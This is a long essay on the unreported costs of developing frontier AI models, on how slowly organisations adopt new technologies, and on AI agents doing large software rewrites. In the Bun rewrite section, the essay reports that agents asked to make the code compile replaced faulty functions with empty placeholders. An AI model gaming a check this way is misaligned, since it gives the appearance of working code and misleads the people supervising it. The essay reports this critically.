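Developers start by gathering text, mostly from the web. They remove duplicates and junk, then decide how much of each kind of text to use. Intuition is a poor guide to these choices. Hugging Face reports that scientific papers can make small models worse, even though they look like excellent training material. When Meta built OPT-175B, its equivalent of GPT-3, it left out parts of a popular public collection, partly because those parts seemed to make training unstable (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022, *OPT*).

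Some bad data still gets into training. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) traces two early jumps in the loss (the model's prediction error) to passages such as one made up of a single repeated token. The team also found duplicates in the data partway through the run, but kept training on them because removing them would have been awkward.

Someone who downloads a model's weights does not get any of this data. *WARP* (2026) presents a way to estimate from the weights alone which subjects a developer used in a model's later training, and in what proportions. The estimate would help someone trying to copy the model, but they would still have to find and clean the documents.

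Developers choose between settings by training small models and changing one thing at a time, which is called an ablation. *LinMix* (2026) uses thousands of tiny models to test a method for choosing the proportions of the data. Each took between 0.2 and 2.6 GPU-hours to train (a GPU-hour is one AI chip working for one hour), compared with about 1,700 for the largest model in the study. Hugging Face ran more than 100 ablations for SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, but still had to restart the main run after 1 trillion of its 11 trillion tokens because of a problem the small tests had not revealed.

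Papers often leave out much of this work. *DeepLoop* (2026), a paper on a change to the transformer, is unusual in disclosing how much it left out. Its main reported experiments took about 3,700 GPU-hours and unreported experiments took another 7,000, so the paper covers about a third of the computation. For *LinMix*, the reported experiments took about 34,000 of the project's 51,000 GPU-hours, or about two-thirds.

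### Keeping thousands of chips running

No single chip can train a large model in a reasonable time, so developers divide the work among thousands. The chips must constantly exchange results, and one slow chip can delay all the others. Much of the software is public, including Nvidia's widely used training program Megatron-LM, which has about 93,000 lines of core code. Getting the best performance from such software is harder than obtaining it. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* estimated that only three to five other laboratories had done DeepSeek's optimisations well.

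The best public records of large training runs are dated, because companies now use much larger clusters, but they still show what kinds of problems to expect. The figures for BLOOM, an open model Hugging Face helped organise, come from the survey *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024). The other figures come from the developers' own reports, including *LLM360 K2* (2025) and Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

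| Model | Chips | Recorded trouble |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 384 | 1–2 chip failures a week |
| K2 (65 billion parameters) | 480 | Hardware problems almost every week |
| OPT-175B | 992 | At least 35 manual and an estimated 70 or more automatic restarts in two months |
| Llama 3 405B | 16,384 | 466 interruptions in 54 days |

Meta's training of Llama 3 had 466 interruptions in 54 days. Engineers had planned 47 of them. The other 419 came about once every three hours, mostly because of faulty hardware. Yet the chips spent more than 90 per cent of the 54 days on useful training, so the average interruption took up less than 17 minutes. Software handled all but three of the interruptions without much human help.

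Without such software, the run would have made almost no progress. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) puts the usual time to stop, diagnose and restart a job at several hours or even days. At three hours each, the run's 466 interruptions would have taken up more than the entire 54 days. Glenn Lockwood estimates that the training run for OPT-175B was active only 52 to 59 per cent of the time, even though it had far fewer chips that could fail.

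More chips mean more failures. If chips fail independently and each runs for M hours on average between failures, a job that needs all N of them will run for

average time between failures = M / N

Meta has reported that jobs on 1,024 chips ran for an average of 7.9 hours between failures, according to *TrainMover* (2024). At that rate, a job on sixteen times as many chips should fail about every half hour. The Llama 3 run, which was that size, averaged 2.7 hours between failures, so its hardware was evidently several times more reliable per chip, unless Meta counted failures differently in the two cases.

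Some faults give no error message. A chip may return wrong numbers, or a job may hang without crashing. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that ByteDance detected 5,948 of these hidden failures in three months, along with 38,236 obvious ones. Engineers can find hidden failures only if they already know what a healthy run looks like, which is hard to learn without having done one.

Developers learn quickly from experience with large training runs. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) describes an organisation that lost a lot of progress on a large run because each restart went back to an old saved copy of the model. A month later, it saved copies more often while training a model with 123 billion parameters, and lost much less.

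### When the training itself goes wrong

A training run can also fail when all the chips work. The loss may suddenly jump and sometimes never recovers. The OPT team could usually rescue the run by going back to an earlier saved copy and lowering the learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the weights. The team also tried a different training algorithm, but progress soon stalled and they switched back. Meta published the team's logbook of these decisions, so later developers can read about the failed attempts as well as the final settings.

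Two years later, Meta's Llama 3 team saw few jumps in the loss and did not have to step in. But *K2-Horizon* (2026) still describes restarts and returns to earlier copies during the training of a 375-billion-parameter model. For a smaller, 32-billion-parameter model in the same family, only 52 per cent of the jumps came in the first 40 per cent of training, so a stable start did not guarantee that training would stay stable.

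### From a text predictor to a useful model

At this point the model can continue a piece of text but follows instructions poorly. Developers then train it further on examples, human preferences and tasks with checkable answers. The Llama 3 team did this in six rounds. In each round, people compared answers from different models and sometimes corrected them. The team also had its latest model write 10 to 30 answers to a prompt, then used a second model trained on people's preferences to pick the best. The data from early rounds contained too many emojis, exclamation marks and apologies, so the team wrote rules to clean it.

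The report describes the methods, but anyone copying them would have to collect their own ratings and find their own model's recurring faults. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts data-related spending at OpenAI and Anthropic, including spending on practice tasks for this stage, in the billions of dollars.

Ai2, a non-profit institute, gives an unusually complete timetable for building a model in *Olmo 3* (2025). Its 32-billion-parameter model took about 56 days on up to 1,024 chips. The first 47 days were spent learning from text, and the rest on further training and tests. The final stage took five days, including at least one lost to unstable equipment. After releasing the model, the team continued that stage for another 21 days on 224 chips to produce a better version.

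Testing is routine too, but testing mistakes can mislead developers' decisions at every earlier stage. Hugging Face advises developers to check that they can reproduce other models' published scores before they train anything. Meta's OPT team could not reproduce one of GPT-3's published results, even when it tested GPT-3 itself through OpenAI's service. The team suspected that the two companies had run the test differently.

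### How much of the spending is hidden?

The final training run is only part of the cost of developing a frontier model, though it is so expensive that people often mistake it for the whole. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, with only about a tenth going to the final runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, basic research, synthetic training data and models that were never released.

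The estimate is rough. Its total starts from press reports of investor documents, which showed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, a cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch assumed two years, which makes the research spending $2 billion. It then estimated the cost of each released model. For GPT-4.5, the most expensive, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 an hour. Multiplying the low values gives $130 million, and multiplying the high values gives $1.2 billion. Even the higher figure would leave most of the $5 billion for other work.

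Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found a similar pattern at two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending before going public. Final runs took 12 per cent of Z.ai's research computing budget and 23 per cent of MiniMax's. The share can be higher in much smaller projects. SmolLM3's main run took 276,480 GPU-hours, or 63 per cent of the total, while ablations and debugging took 161,280.

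The reported cost of training a model can leave out much of the cost of developing it. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gave a training cost of $5.576 million for DeepSeek's V3 model, or about 2.8 million GPU-hours at $2 each, and said plainly that this excluded earlier research and trial runs. Willison concluded at the time that it was now possible to train a frontier-class model for less than $6 million, and many people took the figure for the whole cost of developing V3. If final runs took the same share of DeepSeek's computing budget as at OpenAI or MiniMax, the full computing cost would have been between $25 million and $58 million, before salaries. DeepSeek was still efficient, since Meta had used 11 times as many GPU-hours on Llama 3.1-405B.

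### What a copier saves by skipping the failures

The $5.576 million is arguably a better guide to what a well-informed copier would spend on chips than to what DeepSeek itself spent. If a fraction f of the original computing budget went on the final run, and the copier has to repeat a fraction q of everything else, then:

computing cost ratio = f + q(1 − f)

| Original developer | Copier repeats nothing else | Repeats a quarter | Repeats half |
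|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| Z.ai | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| MiniMax | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| Hugging Face (SmolLM3) | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.82 |

A copier of OpenAI would have to repeat about three-fifths of the other work to reach Mansfield's average imitation cost ratio of 0.65. The first column is too optimistic because some of that work was not failure, and a copier may need to repeat parts of it, such as making artificial training data. A copier will also make its own mistakes. But a copier of the 2024 models would not have to repeat the part of OpenAI's spending that went to later products.

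If followers skip most of the experiments, we would expect them to spend a larger share of their budgets on final training runs than the leaders do. MiniMax did, though its share falls to about 12 per cent if its video models are left out of the final runs. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of large-scale distillation from Claude. Z.ai, also behind the frontier, had a share close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question.

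There is better evidence that followers save on labour. Dozens of people spent a year building BLOOM, partly because they had to create much of the software and data themselves. Hugging Face now thinks two or three people with enough chips could do the first stage of training for a model like Llama 3. They would start from a design that others had already debugged, as Moonshot did when it based Kimi K2 on DeepSeek-V3. Such a team would still need good data and more people for the later stages. Hugging Face has also trained many models, so it may underestimate how much its own staff know.

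### How often can outsiders reproduce an AI paper?

Most AI papers describe something far smaller than a frontier model, so reproducing them tests the written method without requiring a huge cluster. In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, Raff (2019) tried to implement 255 papers published between 1984 and 2017 without looking at any accompanying code, to see whether the paper was enough. He succeeded with about 64 per cent, and did much better when the papers' authors answered his questions. This fits Collins's findings about lasers, though authors who reply may also be the ones who wrote clearer papers.

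One person's attempts cannot show what a larger team would have managed, and releasing code has become more common since then. But released code can conflict with the paper it accompanies. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) reports an attempt to reproduce a paper on planning whose appendix called for 10 passes through the data, while the published code was set to 100. The four training runs cost about $24 in total, but interpreting their results took several hundred hours of computation on a laptop.

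An influential result can be wrong in a way that matters only to large developers. In 2020, OpenAI researchers published a rule for dividing a growing computing budget between a larger model and more data. In 2022, a DeepMind team found that the rule gave too little to data and that model size and data should grow together. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) recounts how later researchers traced the error partly to the small size of the 2020 experiments. Faithfully reproducing those experiments would have given the same misleading answer.

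### A few large ideas or many small ones?

How much a leaked idea is worth depends on whether AI improves through a few large ideas or many small ones. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky have long disagreed about which is true. Researchers compare methods by how much computation they save, so a new method that reaches the same result with a tenth of the computation has a gain of 10. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated the total gain between 2012 and 2023 at about 22,000.

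Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out where the savings in computation came from by training small transformers and removing improvements one at a time. Most of the improvements had each saved less than half the computation. Multiplying the separate gains, including the gain from replacing an older kind of network called the LSTM, gave a 21.7-fold saving, but the changes together achieved only a 7.9-fold saving because some of them overlapped.

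The transformer's advantage over the LSTM, however, grew with the amount of computation. Suppose the avoidable part of the loss falls in proportion to C^(−α) for the old method and C^(−β) for the new one, where C is the computation. The gain is then:

gain = k × C^(1 − α/β)

Here k is a constant. If α and β are equal, the gain is the same at every scale. If α is 80 per cent of β, a thousandfold increase in computation quadruples the gain.

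Gundlach and colleagues extended their measurements to the computing budgets of 2023 and attributed a 352-fold gain to the transformer, a 3.7-fold gain to the corrected rule for dividing the budget, and a 2.6-fold gain to everything else they counted. Multiplied together, these make a gain of about 3,400-fold. The transformer and the corrected rule account for 88 per cent of it on a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply.

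This extrapolates a long way from models with at most 29 million parameters. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings might have improved the LSTM, and their total is still a factor of 6.5 below the earlier estimate. The 2024 study had found little sign that gains depended on scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that gains depend on scale but suggests another reason: companies may have looked for methods that work best at large scale because they were scaling up anyway, and might have found other methods if chips had been scarce.

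Gundlach and colleagues also did no experiments on data. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published in September 2026, combined public training methods and text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better data gave a gain of 12, compared with 3.7 for better methods. Cleaning data is almost entirely routine effort, and no single idea explains the improvement. But these models were also small, and small models may benefit more from careful data selection because they can absorb less.

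Both studies probably undervalue changes that mainly make a large run possible, and the podcast's researchers say this of their own result. A change that stops the loss from exploding may save almost no computation in a small test, just as Bosch's double wall would have added nothing to the yield of Haber's laboratory apparatus. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives another example. The original transformer needed too much memory to handle long texts efficiently. A 2019 change cut the memory but made the model somewhat worse, and later refinements restored most of the lost quality.

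The two largest ideas in Gundlach and colleagues' account have been public for years, so they cannot explain today's differences between companies. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared the scores of 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025 on one broad test. They attributed 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier to computation. Company-specific methods mattered more for smaller models, where some developers needed up to 61 times less computation than others for the same score. Even leaving out the most and least efficient tenth, efficiency also varied about 41-fold between models from the same company, perhaps because some were experiments or specialised for other tasks.

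These results suggest that a rival with all of a leader's methods but far fewer chips would still fall behind at the frontier. They do not show that buying the chips would be enough to keep up. The computation used to train the best model in the sample grew almost 5,000-fold in about two years, and the study attributes the resulting improvement to scale. But a company can use that much computation only if it has enough data, a stable training method and software that can recover from failures every few hours. The study therefore attributes to computation much of what this routine work contributed.

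## How much work does it take to put an AI model to use in a particular field?

A company can buy access to a frontier model in minutes. But the model was not trained on the company's files, its old software or how its staff divide their work, so somebody has to adapt the model and the company to each other. Economists use the term co-invention for the changes to processes, data, skills and organisation that users must make before they benefit from a general technology. Bresnahan and Greenstein (1996), in *Technical Progress and Co-invention in Computing and in the Uses of Computers*, studied how co-invention slowed an earlier change in business computing.

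In the late 1980s large organisations ran their accounts, cash machines and reservations on big central computers called mainframes. Networks of smaller machines, called client/server systems, were meant to do the same jobs and be easier to use. Engineers had already built prototypes, and many people in the industry expected a quick switch. Bresnahan and Greenstein took 12,545 American sites that had a mainframe in 1989, close to 60 per cent of the country's large computer users, and followed them until 1994.

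The organisations with the most complicated systems switched last, although a popular theory held that they would switch first because they had the most to gain. Rebuilding complicated or unusual programs was expensive, and the software on sale did little to reduce the cost. The data did not support the other explanations, that suppliers such as IBM had locked their customers in or that computer departments were obstructing the change. Hardware typically took only a fifth to a quarter of a computer centre's budget, so cheaper machines could not lower the total by much.

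The study left out new organisations that had never owned a mainframe. They probably found the new systems easier to adopt because they had nothing to convert.

### What does the user have to supply?

Suppose an insurance company wants a model to assess claims for damaged cars. The model will need the claim, the policy and the photographs, which may be in three databases with different access rules. Some of the company's rules for assessing claims may be known only to experienced assessors, who will have to write them down. Engineers then have to connect the model to the programs that store the records and pay the claims, some of which may be decades old.

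The company also has to test the model on its own claims, because a public benchmark does not show how well the model handles them. If the model makes a serious mistake in a fraction p of cases, the chance that it gets through n cases without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to about 5 per cent when:

n = 3 / p

To be reasonably sure that fewer than one in a thousand claims contain a serious mistake, the company needs a person to check about 3,000 claims in a row without finding one. It may have to repeat the test whenever the developer replaces the model.

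Using a model also changes people's jobs. If the model settles the easy claims, the assessors will see only the difficult and disputed ones, so their old targets will no longer make sense and new staff will have no simple cases to learn on. Someone must also be responsible for the model's mistakes. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* predicts that people will remain liable for AI systems even when the systems do most of the work. In some fields, a regulator has to approve the system before anyone uses it.

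### Factories and the electric motor

In *Computer and Dynamo* (1989), the economic historian Paul David compared computers to electric motors to explain why a useful technology can take decades to pay off. Economists at the time were puzzled that computers had done so little for productivity. The first commercial power station opened in 1882, but electricity did not overtake steam as the main source of mechanical power in the United States until 1920.

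In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to the machines. An owner who bought electric motors could keep most of this equipment by using group drive, in which each motor turned a shorter shaft that drove several machines. This saved some energy but left the factory much as it was, and many owners did not think it worth the trouble. According to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*, many owners who considered electric drive still chose steam until about 1910.

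The larger gains came from unit drive, in which every machine had its own motor. David and Wright (1999) describe the effects in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*. Machines no longer had to line up with a shaft, so owners could arrange them in the order of the work, and materials moved through faster. Without heavy shafts overhead, a factory could be a light, single-storey building. Workers could alter one department without shutting down the others. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, likewise considers the extra output from the same labour and capital more important than the energy savings.

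Owners had good reasons to wait. Their old factories still worked, scrapping them early would have lost money, and electricity from the utilities became much cheaper only after about 1914. Electricity's share of the power used in American manufacturing rose from just over 50 per cent in 1919 to nearly 80 per cent in 1929. Over the same decade, manufacturing output relative to inputs of labour and capital grew by more than 5 per cent a year, up from less than 1 per cent a year over about the previous three decades. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main groups of industries.

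The end of mass immigration from Europe also contributed to the surge by making labour scarce. Hourly wages in industry, relative to prices, were 50 to 70 per cent higher after 1920 than a decade earlier, so employers had a new reason to get more from each worker. Still, electricity already supplied half of the factories' power when the surge began, so anyone judging only by the number of electric motors would have expected the gains much sooner.

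### How long do technologies take to reach other countries?

Economists have also measured diffusion across many technologies. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimated adoption lags, the time between a technology's invention and its adoption in a given country. The average lag was 45 years for 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo) extended the work to 31 technologies and 139 countries and found an average of 41 years. The table shows some of their results.

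| Technology | Year of invention | Average adoption lag (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Rail freight | 1825 | 75 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

The 18 technologies invented before 1950 had an average lag of about 58 years, and the 13 invented since then averaged about 17 years. Part of this fall is an artefact, because data that end in 2023 cannot include a 50-year lag for something invented in 2009. But Comin and Hobijn (2008) noted in an earlier version of their paper that the lags had been shrinking throughout the two centuries, beginning long before digital technology.

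An adoption lag shows when a technology arrives in a country, but it is a poor guide to how much people then use it. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing economies use the technologies they have adopted only about 53 per cent as intensively as rich ones. For AI, this gap in use is likely to matter more than the adoption lag. In most countries, anyone with an internet connection can use a chatbot on the day of its release, so the remaining delay is mostly inside organisations.

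### American factories that adopted AI

*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is the best large study of what happens inside firms, and it covers manufacturing. The team worked with the US Census Bureau to collect data on AI use in 2017 and 2021, and combined these data with census and tax records to get tens of thousands of observations. The data predate ChatGPT, so they cover earlier kinds of AI, such as systems that inspect photographs of products for defects.

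Factories that used more AI were less productive at first. A one-standard-deviation increase in an index of AI use was associated with productivity 1.33 percentage points lower, after controlling for the factory's size, age, equipment and computing. This probably understates the loss, because factories that expected to gain the most were more likely to adopt AI early. To correct for this, McElheran and colleagues used only the differences in AI use that they could link to whether a factory had reported a shortage of AI skills. The estimated loss rose to about 60 percentage points.

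A loss that large is hard to believe for a typical factory. The estimate applies only to factories whose use of AI depended on the skills shortage, and it assumes that the shortage affected productivity in no other way. But a factory that cannot find AI specialists may well be short of other skilled people too. The evidence that there was a loss is stronger than the evidence for its size, because a comparison of the same factories from 2012 to 2017 also found a loss.

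Factories that adopted AI also had more half-finished goods waiting between steps, bought more industrial robots and cut jobs, which suggests where the trouble came from. Older firms suffered most. Many of them dropped routines such as tracking production targets, and this accounted for about a third of their loss.

Between 2017 and 2021, factories that had adopted AI by 2017 grew faster than the others in revenue, employment and output per worker. Economists call this pattern of an initial dip followed by a rise a J-curve. But the later figures cover only factories that survived, so they leave out any that closed partly because of the dip.

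### Self-driving taxis

Self-driving taxis needed little co-invention from their passengers, who only have to download an app, but they still took a long time to reach the public. In 2004 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, held a race for driverless vehicles across the Mojave Desert, and the best one covered about seven miles. In the 2005 race, five vehicles finished a 132-mile course. Google started a self-driving car project in 2009, and in 2015 a blind man rode alone in one of its cars on public roads in Austin, Texas. The project became Waymo, which began charging passengers near Phoenix in 2018, mostly with a safety driver on board. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public there in October 2020, 15 years after the 2005 race.

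Most of that time went on making the car reliable in rare situations, which is routine effort by the developer rather than the user. This work was necessary because a car that needs a person's help even once a day still needs a driver. Proving that reliability also takes a long time. American roads see about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so by the formula above, a company would need about 250 million miles without a death to be reasonably sure that its cars were safer. Oh reports in *Waymo's now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week* that Waymo's cars had driven 171 million miles by the end of 2025. Evidence about less serious crashes builds up sooner because they are much more common.

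Waymo's service grew quickly once it worked. It gave 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and 500,000 a week about two years later. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports that the company had 4,000 cars in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027. *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports* (Collins, 2026) lists 15 American cities where Waymo operates. Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive, said in February that the company would pass a million paid rides a week by the end of the year.

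Launching Waymo's driverless taxis in a new city takes much less work than launching them in the first. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026), Waymo can sometimes go from mapping a city to selling rides in a few months, but it moves much more slowly where a city or state has no rules for driverless taxis. It also has problems unrelated to driving. Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, yet Hubbard (2026) found in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that its cars carried no passenger for nearly half of their miles.

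All this has been expensive. In 2026 Waymo raised $16 billion from investors and borrowed another $5 billion. General Motors spent more than $10 billion on a rival, Cruise. In 2023 a Cruise car hit and dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, and California suspended the company's permits. General Motors stopped funding Cruise in December 2024.

### From simulated patients to real ones

In medicine, the gap between demonstrating an AI system and putting it into service is easy to see. *Building Medical Superintelligence*, published by Microsoft AI in October 2026, tested the company's MAI-DxO system and general physicians on simulated cases, which they worked through by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from a leading medical journal, the system was right 83 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for physicians who had reference materials. On more typical emergency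 cases, the scores were 80 and 47 per cent.

These are large differences, but in a simulated case, unlike in a clinic, the patient is always available and somebody already knows the diagnosis. To use such a system, a hospital would have to connect it to patient records, get any required regulatory approval and decide which doctor acts on its suggestions. The hospital would also want to know whether patients recover better, which requires a trial with real patients that can take years. A more accurate diagnosis may not help much if no treatment exists or the patient cannot get an appointment.

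An earlier and much simpler system shows why hospitals need to test such models on their own patients. Epic, which sells software for medical records, supplied hospitals with a model that warned of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The model was easy to connect because it came with software the hospitals already used, and hundreds adopted it before outsiders had checked it properly. Wong and colleagues (2021) then tested it on nearly 28,000 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. The model missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis, even though it raised an alert for 18 per cent of all patients.

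Regulatory approval is not always a barrier. By 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised more than a thousand medical devices that use AI, most of them for reading scans. But a device that reads scans does one narrow job, so it is far easier to test than a system that might suggest any diagnosis.

### Is AI a "normal" technology?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's largest effects to take decades. Narayanan told O'Reilly that adoption depends on how fast people can change their behaviour and organisations can find new ways of doing business. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI with electricity and the internet, which they also call normal even though both transformed the economy. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* divides their account into four steps: inventing a method, turning it into a product, getting people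 to use the product, and changing organisations, laws and habits to suit it. Faster progress in the first step does little to speed up the last.

Much of what has happened since looks faster. Four years after the release of ChatGPT, more than a billion people use AI. Electric lighting and the personal computer each took 30 years to reach half of households, according to Inference Magazine. Fortune reported from a securities filing that Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, 12 times as much as a year earlier. The writer Benjamin Todd put the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion a year by July.

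Programmers have adopted AI especially fast, and at the leading AI companies it now writes most of the code. Even in 2023, one experiment found that programmers with an AI assistant finished a task 56 per cent faster, while another study found a gain of 14 per cent for call-centre staff (both cited in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025). Programming needs unusually little co-invention because the code is already on a computer, programmers can often check a change by running it and undo it if it fails, and they can build the links to other systems themselves.

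Official surveys of businesses show slower growth. Eurostat found that 20 per cent of European Union firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5 per cent in 2024. In the US Census Bureau's survey, the share of firms using AI to produce goods or services rose from 3.7 per cent in autumn 2023 to 9.7 per cent in August 2025. Both shares have probably risen since. In both figures, a small shop counts the same as a large bank.

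Effects on the whole economy are even harder to find. In a 2025 McKinsey survey cited by Baily and colleagues, 80 per cent of respondents, mostly from large companies, saw no tangible effect of generative AI on their company's earnings. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

### How can use grow so fast while productivity barely moves?

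Counting users does not show how much of their work AI affects. If workers use AI for a share h of all working hours, and it saves a share s of the time on that work, then:

total saving = h × s

In August 2024, almost 40 per cent of American adults under 65 used generative AI, according to *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* by Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. But they used it for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of all working hours. If it saved a quarter of the time on that work, it saved between 0.1 and 0.9 per cent of all working hours. Even a 0.9 per cent gain would be hard to distinguish from normal fluctuations in national statistics. If the share of hours rose to 20 per cent, the saving would be 5 per cent, which would be easy to see.

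Revenue can mislead in the same way. A hundred billion dollars a year is a huge amount for two young companies, but it is only about a third of 1 per cent of American GDP, and many of their customers are abroad. Some customers may also still be in the dip of the J-curve, paying for AI while they reorganise. Others may get benefits that GDP does not count, such as free advice at home.

Narayanan and Kapoor's timescale of decades already looks too long for programming. It is more plausible for work that involves physical equipment, licences or a risk of serious harm. Even oliviahelens, who criticises their essay in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that AI spreads slowly where safety is critical. But Waymo's record suggests that growth can be fast after a slow start. Its weekly rides rose tenfold in about two years once the service worked.

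A larger disagreement is whether co-invention will continue to take as much work as it did for mainframes and motors. AI agents may be able to do some of the work of fitting AI into a business, whereas electric motors could not help redesign the factories that used them. Inference Magazine expects most deployment difficulties to shrink as models learn to carry out longer tasks, and forecasts that AI will add 3 to 9 percentage points to annual economic growth in the near future. It thinks the lower end is more likely, because people will still have to accept liability and do the parts of a job that require being there in person.

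## Can AI do the routine work itself?

Software offers the best evidence of how much routine work AI agents can take over, because all the work happens on a computer and it is easy to check whether the result runs. In 2026, several engineers used agents for jobs that would once have taken a team a year or more.

### Half a million lines in 11 days

In May 2026 the programmer Jarred Sumner moved Bun, a program that runs and packages JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that agents running Anthropic's Claude took 11 days to turn the 535,496 lines of the old version into a new one that passed all of Bun's tests. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. At public prices the AI use would have cost around $165,000, or about $55,000 for each engineer-year in that estimate.

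Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote the answers up as a guide. He tried the method on three files before running the agents on all 1,448. For each file, one agent translated and two others looked for mistakes, seeing the changes but not the translator's reasoning. At the peak, about 64 agents were working at once.

According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the agents had rewritten all the code within about two days, but none of it ran. An early attempt to compile it produced about 16,000 errors. The agents spent most of the 11 days fixing those errors, getting the program to start, and then working through the failing tests.

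The agents also needed close supervision. Early on, they kept undoing one another's changes. When Sumner asked them to get the code to compile, they replaced some of the faulty functions with empty placeholders. He usually corrected their instructions rather than the code. Willison (2026), in *8th July 2026*, called the project "an extremely sophisticated piece of agentic engineering". Sumner had also written the first version of Bun himself, so a less experienced person might have taken much longer.

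The 11 days also don't include the work needed to release the Rust version. Eight weeks later it was still a public preview, although Anthropic, which owns Bun and employs Sumner, had already built it into its own coding tool. By then the team had found and fixed 19 bugs that the move to Rust had introduced. Most came from lines of code that look the same in both languages but behave differently.

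GitHub also used AI to rewrite the software that runs its Copilot coding agent. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, November 2026) reports that the new version has more than 800,000 lines of Rust and took about three and a half months. One engineer, backed by a team, did most of the work with AI. The engineer put the AI bill at about $120,000 and thought the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

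### Why a working original makes it easier

Bun's tests, which contain more than a million separate checks, are written in a third language, TypeScript, so Sumner could run them on both the old and new versions. A failed check showed an agent roughly where the problem was, and the agent could read the Zig code to see what should have happened. In terms of the earlier formula for trial and error (delay = n × d / k), the tests made each trial short and let dozens of agents run trials in parallel. They also showed whether a change had helped, whereas the Glasgow physicists could not tell this from a low reading.

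Someone who starts from an idea has to decide what the program should do and then write the tests. A mistake in either can go unnoticed for a long time.

A copier often lacks the original's source code but can still run the program and use it as a reference. In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 Claude agents write a compiler, a program that turns code into machine instructions. It was about 100,000 lines long and cost just under $20,000. The agents got stuck when they tried to compile Linux, because they all kept hitting the same bug. Carlini then used GCC, an established compiler, for most of the Linux files, chosen at random, and the new compiler for the rest. If the result failed, the bug had to be in the few files the new compiler had handled, so different agents could look for different bugs.

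The same month, the internet company Cloudflare announced that one engineer working with AI had rebuilt most of Next.js, a toolkit for making websites, in about a week for around $1,100. Next.js is maintained by Vercel, a Cloudflare competitor, but its code and tests are public, and the engineer reused many of the tests.

Copying a closed product from its behaviour alone is harder. Alibaba's Qwen team tests this with RecreationBench, in which an agent must rebuild an application that it can operate only by clicking and typing. The Decoder's *Alibaba’s open-weight Qwen3.8-Max takes on long-horizon AI tasks* (2026) reports that the test covers desktop, phone and web applications. An agent can learn what the buttons do, but it may never see how the program handles a rare error or a million users at once. It also gets none of the data the original's owner has collected.

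### Building from a paper

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents could reproduce AI research without seeing the original code. The team took 20 papers from a leading 2024 conference and worked with the papers' authors to break the results into 8,316 separate requirements. An AI judge decides whether an agent has met each one, and the agent's score is the weighted percentage of requirements it meets.

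The best model in the main test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0 per cent. On three of the papers, the best of three attempts by people with doctoral training in machine learning scored 41.4 per cent after 48 hours of work, while OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6 per cent. o1 was ahead at first, but its score hardly rose after the first hour, while the people kept improving.

Scores are now far higher. In August 2026, Qwen reported scores of 93.0 for its Qwen3.8-Max, 90.5 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 88.8 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Qwen's previous model scored 64.8.

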